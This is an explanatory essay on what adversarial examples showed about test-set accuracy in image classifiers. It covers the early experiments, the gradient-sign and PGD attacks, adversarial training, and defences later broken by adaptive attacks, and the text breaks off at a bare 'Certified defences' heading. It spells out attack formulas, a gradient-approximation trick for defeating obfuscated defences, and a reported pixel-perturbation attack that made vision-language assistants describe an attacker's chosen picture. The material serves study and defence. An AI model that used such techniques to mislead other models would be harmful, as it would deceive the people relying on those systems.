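# What adversarial examples revealed about average-case accuracy as evidence of competence

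## What test-set accuracy measures, and what it is taken to show

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. In most research, an attacker takes an ordinary input, usually a photograph that the model labels correctly, and makes a change that people barely notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named these inputs and reported finding one for every image tried, on networks that scored well for the time.

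Researchers had called such networks competent largely because of their accuracy on images kept out of training. Adversarial examples raised the question of what that accuracy had been evidence for. In this debate, "competence" covers at least three different claims, and only one of them follows from the statistics behind test-set accuracy.

### Classifiers, images and three datasets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this debate are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples.

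A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Each such list is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Two points are close together when the pixels of their images differ little. The classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority that look like static.

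MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two of the three collections of labelled images that recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was the standard point of comparison for over a decade and now serves mostly as a sanity check. The best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers, and the test set also has 10,000 images.

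ImageNet is much larger and harder. Its curators gathered photographs through web search engines and had at least ten crowd workers label each one, and the version that researchers compete on has 1,000 classes, of which 120 are breeds of dog. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount how a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors there by about ten percentage points in 2012, and how the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. (Papers often score ImageNet models on a part of the data called the validation set, because the official test images come without labels. For present purposes it is a test set.)

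### Why a held-out score is sound

The usual way to score a classifier is to split the labelled data in two, train on one part and count mistakes on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it became standard because DARPA, the American defence research agency, had spent years funding ambitious promises about machine vision and translation with no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA began to require concrete tasks, public training data and scores on data that the builders had not seen.

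Suppose the test images are drawn independently from a fixed source of labelled images, which statisticians call a distribution, and the classifier was finished before anyone looked at them. Each test image is then like a toss of the same biased coin, where the probability of a wrong answer is the classifier's true error rate on that source. The test error is the proportion of wrong answers. Averaged over many possible test sets, it equals the true error rate, and for a large test set it will rarely be far off.

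How far off is a matter of arithmetic. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that for n test images

P( |test error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t. The margin that holds with 95% confidence is then √(ln 40 / 2n), a case of the hold-out bound that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states as a theorem. For n = 10,000 this comes to √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images therefore has a true accuracy somewhere between about 93.6% and 96.4%. With 1,000 images the margin would be 4.3 points, and with a million it would be 0.14. Halving it takes four times as many images. (These figures are cautious, since the inequality holds whatever the true error rate is. The ordinary formula for a proportion near 95% gives a margin of about 0.4 points at 10,000 images.)

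This calculation does not depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the shape of the distribution. A record of which answers were right and wrong is enough to measure a classifier's error rate to within about a percentage point, even if one knows nothing about how the classifier works.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for this guarantee: the test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Nobody can test the second condition directly. Researchers most obviously strain the first by reusing the same test sets for years. If 100 classifiers are all fixed in advance, the margin of error on 10,000 images grows only slightly, to 2.0 percentage points for all of them at once. If researchers design each new classifier in response to earlier scores, *Model Similarity Mitigates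 Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a possible bias on the order of √(k/n) for k models and n test examples, or about ten percentage points for the same numbers. That study also cites replications in which popular benchmarks held up far better than this.

A subtler limit is that the guarantee is about an average over the distribution, so inputs that the distribution never produces don't affect it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of a drinker who avoids coffee costing less than one euro. The drinker collects ratings only of more expensive coffee, so a predictor trained on those ratings can learn nothing about cheap coffee. This raises neither the predictor's measured error nor its true error, because the same drinker will keep avoiding cheap coffee. The predictor may still be hopeless on cheap coffee, and nobody will find out until it is used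 on some by a person with different habits or a motive to make it fail.

### Three things people conclude from a high score

The modest conclusion is that the classifier will be right about as often on new images from the same source as it was on the test images. The sampling argument supports exactly this conclusion, and no adversarial example contradicts it.

People also conclude that the classifier has learned the features that people use, so that it labels a picture "dog" because of the muzzle and the ears. The sampling argument does not support this conclusion, because the score for an image depends only on the classifier's label and the recorded label. Two classifiers get the same score if they return the same labels on the test images, even if one responds to the shape of a dog and the other to the grass dogs tend to stand on. The ImageNet challenge used an even cruder scoring rule.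 It allowed five guesses per image, so a classifier could get full credit for a list that no person who recognised the object would give. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as fully correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

The strongest conclusion is that the classifier will be right wherever a person would be. Szegedy and colleagues describe a version of this as the natural expectation. A network that recognises objects well should withstand small changes to an image, because a small change cannot alter what kind of object the image shows. That premise is true, but it implies nothing about the classifier unless the classifier identifies objects the way people do, and the test score does not establish that. A photograph with faint, carefully chosen speckle added is not another sample from the distribution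 of ordinary photographs. Petersen and Zech make this point formally: a classifier can agree with the human label on every input the distribution can produce and still have adversarial examples just outside that set of inputs.

People probably drew the two stronger conclusions because they are reasonable when the subject is a person. A child who correctly names 9,500 of 10,000 unfamiliar pictures has surely learned to recognise the things in them, and nobody would worry that a little speckle might make her mistake a school bus for an ostrich. That confidence comes mainly from long experience with children, and the score adds only a little to it. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, a measurement and some assumptions together imply an inference, and stronger inferences need more assumptions. People lacked such experience with neural networks, and they left the assumptions mostly unstated.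 Hardt reports the critics' charge that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially when people use them to compare humans with machines.

### Measuring small changes

To study errors near correctly classified images, one needs a measure of "near". Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels, one number for each. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₘ|

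L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the other in L-infinity but only about a third as large in L2. A perturbation budget means little without the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

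Neither norm tracks human perception very well. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that a viewer would hardly notice if a whole picture moved sideways by one pixel, but for most images this is a large change in any norm of this family. They also prefer a wider definition of adversarial example, which covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to some original. Small norms are still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying errors, because if ε is small enough, a person will give the altered image the same label as the original, so any change of label by the classifier is an error.

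### Average, robust and worst-case error

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Let f be the classifier and (x, y) be an image and its correct label drawn from the distribution. E is the average over such draws, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Average error = E( 1{f(x) ≠ y} )

Robust error at ε = E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} )

Worst-case error = max over all x with g(x) ≠ 0 of 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)}

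The test set estimates average error, and average accuracy is one minus average error. For robust error, an image counts as a mistake if any permitted change to it makes the classifier err. Leaving the image unchanged is permitted, so robust error is never lower than average error, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Worst-case error requires correct labels even for images that no dataset contains. Petersen and Zech define these labels with a "ground-truth" function g, which returns the label a person would give, or 0 if a person would call the image irrelevant or meaningless. Under this definition, worst-case error is 1 if the classifier gets even one recognisable image wrong, and 0 otherwise.

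Robust accuracy is only partly a worst-case measure, though it is often treated as one. It considers the worst allowed change to each image, but then averages the results over images drawn from the distribution. Gilmer and colleagues state that it is an expectation over the data and "not a worst case guarantee". The coin-tossing argument therefore still applies. Each test image either has a harmful change within the budget or has none, so if researchers could always determine which, 10,000 images would be enough to estimate the robust error to within the same 1.36 points. Usually they can only search for a harmful change, and a failed search does not prove that none exists, so published robust accuracies tend to be upper bounds.

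Even a very low average error does not determine the worst-case error. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 3 in 10,000. A single misclassified image would make its worst-case error 1.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart average and robust accuracy can be. A classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 MNIST-sized test images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. An attacker may then change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the usual 256 shades, that is up to 25 shades lighter or darker. Even a fully black or white pixel, which can change in only one direction, has 26 possible values. Each 784-pixel image therefore has at least 26⁷⁸⁴ permitted versions, a number with more than 1,100 digits. If the classifier mislabels at least one version of each of the 9,500 images, they count as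 failures along with the 500 it already got wrong, and its robust accuracy is 0%.

A classifier that labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test images correctly has a test accuracy of 95%, and that figure is still correct even if small changes to the images would cause errors. If images with such changes are rare enough in the distribution, more test sets of the same size would give much the same score. If a second classifier also labels 9,500 of the images correctly, and for 6,000 of those no change within the allowed size causes an error, its robust accuracy is 60%. If the two classifiers have the same true error rate, their accuracy on ordinary test images will not distinguish them, however many images are used.

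## Experiments that searched for errors near correctly classified images

Testing whether a classifier withstands small changes to its inputs requires searching directly for changes that cause errors. Spammers had long done something similar to mail filters. Szegedy and colleagues searched for such changes in image networks in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did so with much less computation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The networks in both sets of experiments were tiny by present standards.

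### The smallest change that produces a wrong label

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption, which is that a network should give the correct class a high probability for any image that differs from a training image too slightly for people to notice. Nearby images that the network misclassifies are evidence against this assumption, which usually went unstated. Researchers admired deep networks for generalising far from their training data, such as by recognising a car from a new angle even though the pixel values differ greatly from those of every training photograph. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that such arguments took generalisation close to the training data for granted.

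To find such images, they took a picture x and a wrong label l and looked for the closest picture that the network would label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a large network, so they solved an easier problem in its place:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the network gives label l a higher probability, and c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. The researchers ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, with different values of c and looked for the smallest change that still produced label l. The routine needs the network's gradients, so the search requires full access to the network. It can also settle on a larger change than necessary, so the true distance to the nearest error may be shorter than the reported distance.

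Their clearest figures come from MNIST. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had a test error of 1.64% and made no mistakes on its training images. After the search altered training images, the network's accuracy on them was 0%. The average distortion, defined as the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels, was 0.058. This means a typical pixel changed by about 15 of the usual 256 shades.

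The 0% accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the search continued until the label changed. With no limit on distance, a search could change any classifier's label by turning a 3 into a real 7. The distance needed was surprisingly short, as a comparison with random noise shows. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the average distortion of the adversarial examples, caused this network no errors, and a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. In one illustration, noise with a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the whole range from black to white, still left an accuracy of 51%. Moving such distances from a digit is harmless in almost every direction, but the optimiser had found a direction that changed the label.

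"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also describes a search for errors near photographs, using AlexNet and a network trained on images from YouTube. For these networks it gives pictures instead of tables of error rates, including a set of altered photographs that AlexNet all labelled "ostrich". It reports that the search worked as reliably on photographs as on digits.

### Errors that one network shares with another

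The obvious possible explanation for these errors was overfitting, in which a network adapts to accidental features of its particular training images. If overfitting was the cause, a network trained differently should have its errors in different places, and an image altered to mislead one network should have little effect on another.

Szegedy and colleagues first tested whether altered images would also mislead models with other architectures. The images they had altered for the 100-unit network caused an error rate of 6.6% in a network with 200 units per layer, which made no errors under Gaussian noise of 0.1. In a simple linear classifier, the error rate was 28.9%, against 5.0% under the noise. In a network built on an autoencoder (a network first trained to reproduce its input), it was only 2%, against 0.8% under the noise. The images therefore transferred, but unevenly, and transfer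 was stronger for images altered to mislead a heavily regularised linear classifier, one whose training had kept its weights small. Those images had a larger average distortion, 0.14, and caused an error rate of 48.1% in the 100-unit network.

The better test removed the shared training data by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Networks A and B learned from one half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. This time the search altered test images, which none of the three networks had seen.

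| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B (same half, different layers) | Errors by C (other half, same layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to mislead A, average distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The top row is a severe test, because a change just large enough to cross A's boundary will not cross another network's boundary if that boundary is slightly farther away. With larger changes, C mislabelled 43% of the images, although A and C shared no training images. Peculiarities of A's half of the training data therefore cannot explain the errors that C also makes. These networks also lack the large gap between training and test error that usually indicates overfitting.

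Overfitting may still be part of the explanation. The enlarged changes worked on 98% of images for B but on less than half for C, so in this comparison changing the training data mattered more than changing the architecture. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because there was only one network in each position. The result rules out an explanation based only on the peculiarities of one network or one sample, but it doesn't show what the networks have in common.

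The experiment by Szegedy and colleagues could not measure how often people would encounter adversarial images, because it chose an error first and then searched for an image that produced it. Its 100% success rate is the share of searches that found such an image, and it can't be used to estimate how often images from a camera or a scanner would cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that networks could generalise so well and still have errors near virtually every test case. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. This was a guess, and they said that they did not know how frequent such images are.

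### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow, since it had to solve a fresh optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss the network was trained to reduce, θ is the network's adjustable numbers, x is the image and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack uses only the signs of these entries. If the entries for three pixels are 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by ε, the most the L-infinity limit allows, and the whole calculation takes one pass of the procedure that computes gradients during training.

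On the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, this step gave a softmax classifier, which is a linear model, an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model of a type then among the best on MNIST, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers, meaning the probability it assigned to them, was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% on the incorrect labels. (That ε applies to preprocessed images and is not on the scale from 0 to 1.)

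A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel move by a quarter of the range from black to white. Over 784 pixels, the change has an L2 norm of 7, more than four times the average in the 2013 search, and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate shifts of this size, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is enough to count the changed labels as errors, even though the alterations are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed a change too small to see, in a photograph from ImageNet. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label given by the network GoogLeNet.

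The simplest experiment in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is also the most conclusive. It trained logistic regression, which gives each pixel one weight and adds up the results, to tell threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. For this model, the gradient-sign step is exactly the most damaging change that ε allows, so 99% is the robust error on those digits, and a stronger search would not find more errors. The maxout network's 89.4% is only a lower bound, because a stronger search might find more.

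When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Two models with unrelated defects would be unlikely to agree so often. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, still misclassified 87.9% of images altered to mislead just one of its members. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these results to the largely linear behaviour that the models share, an explanation that depends on mathematical argument rather than on these error rates.

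Not every network was confident in its wrong answers. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an attack on a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. The network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such low confidence would have warned a user, but these networks generalise poorly.

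### The "Potemkin village" reading

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts built to impress visitors, because it works well on naturally occurring data but inputs that are improbable under the data distribution expose it as a fake.

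The experiments recorded only the labels the models gave to altered images and how confident the models were in them. These results refute the claim that the classifiers are dependable on every image a person would still classify correctly. They don't change the classifiers' scores on ordinary digits, where a maxout network of the same kind had an error rate of only 0.94%.

The Potemkin reading concerns a third sense of competence, whether a classifier has learned what people use to recognise a seven. To infer that reading from the error rates, one must also assume that anything with the concept of a seven would keep its answer under every change that leaves the seven readable. But a classifier's label could also change if it had learned only part of the concept, or all of it along with a sensitivity to something else. The error rates cannot distinguish either case from one in which the classifier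 has learned none of the concept.

Logistic regression provides more evidence because its weights can be inspected. The most damaging change to an image of a three or a seven follows the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits. The claim that the model has not learned the underlying concepts therefore rests on its weights as well as its mistakes. The claim is also least surprising for this model, since few people would expect a weighted sum of pixels to contain the concept of a seven. Goodfellow and colleagues could not inspect deep networks in a comparable way, so they inferred their conclusion about those networks from behaviour.

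"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test of a maxout network, trained on digits, on 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This supports the paper's view that such models behave sensibly only close to the data. But noise has no correct label, so the result is evidence about whether one can trust the network's confidence, not about whether it recognises digits.

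### How researchers received the results

Statisticians soon saw that the result did not contradict the theory of test error. Cosma Shalizi presented the 2013 paper to a machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, in slides titled *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He found no overfitting in any obvious sense, since the networks did well on new examples from the same source. He speculated that a network trained to do well on a finite collection of images, with big gaps around each of them, has no reason to be continuous on a small scale. It is, he wrote, "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Martin Azizyan, in the audience, added that a classifier could be wrong on a set of points close to every image without any effect on its average error. David Choi, also in the audience, wondered whether the effect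 was generic in very high dimensions, where most points of a region lie near its edge. Shalizi also wanted to see the same attack on other kinds of classifier before anyone attributed the problem to neural networks in particular.

The wider reception was more alarmed. In *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, published on the data science news site KDnuggets, Bi (2014) asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking systems. Bi said the 2013 paper had claimed that adversarial examples have low probability, and objected that rare does not mean never. The paper had offered low probability only as a possible explanation. Bi's objection holds however rare the examples are, because a person who wants an error does not have to wait for one to occur by chance.

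Machine learning researchers mostly objected to blaming deep networks. Lipton, in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, replied that many of the problems occur throughout machine learning. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* likewise denied that this was a flaw in deep learning, because linear classifiers fail in the same way. The results on threes and sevens support this. It is a fair defence of deep learning, but it doesn't make test scores more reassuring, because it extends the problem to older methods that people had also judged by their accuracy. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, accepted that deep networks are not especially vulnerable, but rejected the more comforting beliefs that adversarial examples never occur in practice, that they are easy to solve and that human brains make similar mistakes.

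Current vision models still show the effect. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed pixel values by up to 16/255 without access to the models' internals. They got Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a different picture of their choosing in 63.9% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 44.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 30.6%. In a weaker version of the attack on six openly available models, halving the limit on pixel changes cut the success rate from 69.0% to 25.4%.

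## Defences that passed their authors' tests and failed later ones

Researchers responded to adversarial examples by building defended classifiers and reporting how well these withstood attack. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than originally reported. The original evaluations had measured how often particular attacks failed, but readers took the results to show how often any attack would fail. These tests concern a narrow kind of competence, which is whether a classifier is dependable on every image that differs from a test image by no more than a stated amount.

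### Why a failed attack proves little

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An image also has far too many permitted versions to test them all. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robust error exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network.

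Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that does not depend on the defended model defines another distribution of inputs. A high score on those inputs is still average-case accuracy. To test the stronger claim, someone has to study the finished defence and design an attack against it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

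Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, failed in this way. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it withstood both the attack in its original evaluation and the gradient-sign attack. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained why existing attacks had failed. Distillation enlarges the scores that enter the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns scores into probabilities. If one class's score exceeds another's by 40, the lower-scoring class gets a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, and a small change to the image barely affects it. The gradient is then too close to zero for an attack to use.

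Defensive distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner also modified a standard attack by scaling the scores down and making two other minor changes, and it then produced the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images. Distillation had left errors close to the images and only made them harder to find with the usual attacks.

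### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train them. It starts from a random point within the budget around an image x and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

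L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel may then take values from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which Π reduces to 108. The attack updates all the pixels together and recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved path that a single large step would miss.

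PGD could still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on a few images by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

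They then trained networks to solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker seeks the inner maximum while the trainer seeks the outer minimum. Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats this with the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, adjusting the weights at the worst δ reduces the maximum if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

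When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on images made with a single gradient-sign step learned to handle those images but had no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack. Training against PGD could also fail when the network was small. Such networks sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary images well.

The results for the large CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, show how much a robustness figure depends on the attacker's effort:

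| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack, 93.2% after one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% when the attacker could choose the best of 20 runs of 100 steps. Both figures under attack are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so the lower one is more informative.

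Adversarial training also had a price. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% when it trained on ordinary images, so its error rate on unaltered photographs rose from 4.8% to 12.7%. (Whether some loss of this kind is unavoidable is partly a mathematical question.)

### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

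One detector for MNIST was a classifier retrained with an eleventh class, "adversarial", alongside the ten digits. It flagged 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had altered to mislead the original classifier. When they ran the same attack directly on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the original. The detector had learned to recognise the images that one attack produced against one network, rather than a property that all adversarial images share.

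*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), also by Carlini and Wagner, reports attacks that defeated three more defences. An existing attack defeated two of them without modification, so a more careful choice among known attacks would have exposed their weakness.

The best-known re-evaluation took its cases from a single conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose methods claimed to work against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine depended on what they called obfuscated gradients: the defence deprived attackers of a useful gradient and left the errors in place. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. They kept to the budget and the attacker's knowledge that each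 paper had specified, so the defenders could not reply that the rules had changed. (Calls for more explicit and realistic threat models came partly out of this work.)

Thermometer encoding, one such defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. The approximate gradients were slightly wrong but still good enough over many steps. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. The researchers who proposed one of these defences had called an attack over a larger set of alterations "computationally impossible".

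| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

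The two papers whose defences held up both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, about what the original paper had reported. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding gave only 30%, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The encoded network had been trained against a weaker attack and was not robust to a stronger one.

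The count of 18 needs some qualification. One of the seven ICLR methods detected adversarial examples, and its authors said they had not intended it as a defence. The attack on another, Defense-GAN, succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST, leaving 55% accuracy. But the pattern is too consistent to blame on a few careless authors. These papers had passed peer review, and several included attacks designed by their authors against their own defences.

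### When a stronger attacker appears to do worse

Some of these evaluations contained evidence that they had failed. An attacker who knows the network's weights can ignore them and do whatever an attacker without that knowledge would do, so the better-informed attacker should never do worse. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which the reported robustness is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker. Such a result means that the stronger attack missed errors that certainly exist.

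In the thermometer paper's own tests, adversarial images made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network cut it only to 80%. The true robust accuracy could not have been above 67%, because an attacker with full access could also have used the other network's images. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, direct attacks did more damage, as expected, leaving 45.8% accuracy compared with 64.2% for images transferred from a separately trained copy.

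Athalye and colleagues list related checks. A single-step attack should not succeed more often than one that takes many small steps, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses. Attacks should succeed more often when larger changes to the image are allowed. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can replace the whole image. If an attack fails any of these checks, it needs to be fixed before its results are used to judge the defence.

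Passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Every attack in a paper may be failing for the same reason, and the attacks will then still rank in the expected order. Carlini and colleagues offer evaluators a long checklist but warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item.

### Standard attacks and current models

One remedy is to take the choice of attack away from the designers of the defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks, and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. This can give a lower score than any single attack would. If two attacks each fool a network on a different 30% of images, its accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 40% against both.

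A common suite of attacks makes scores comparable and rules out the weakest evaluations. But it is a fixed set of tests, and Carlini and colleagues had warned that existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and might well fail against a new one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore treat AutoAttack scores as upper bounds on robustness. In their experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.78% on clean images to 0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They acknowledge progress on the leaderboard, but judge that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

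No other method has displaced adversarial training, the defence that survived in 2018. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call it the most effective defence among those without proofs of robustness. They also describe a persistent weakness called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Adversarial training has this problem even though ordinary overfitting did not explain the original adversarial examples.

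Larger robust networks consistently get fewer training images wrong. Lee and Chung trained 60 robust models of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six training methods, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. Of the 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small design, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for the deeper WRN-34-10. Bigger networks can learn most of the images that small networks get wrong, so most of those images are not mislabelled or corrupt. The last increase in size removed only 138 images, but four designs are too few to predict where the improvement would stop.

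### Certified defences

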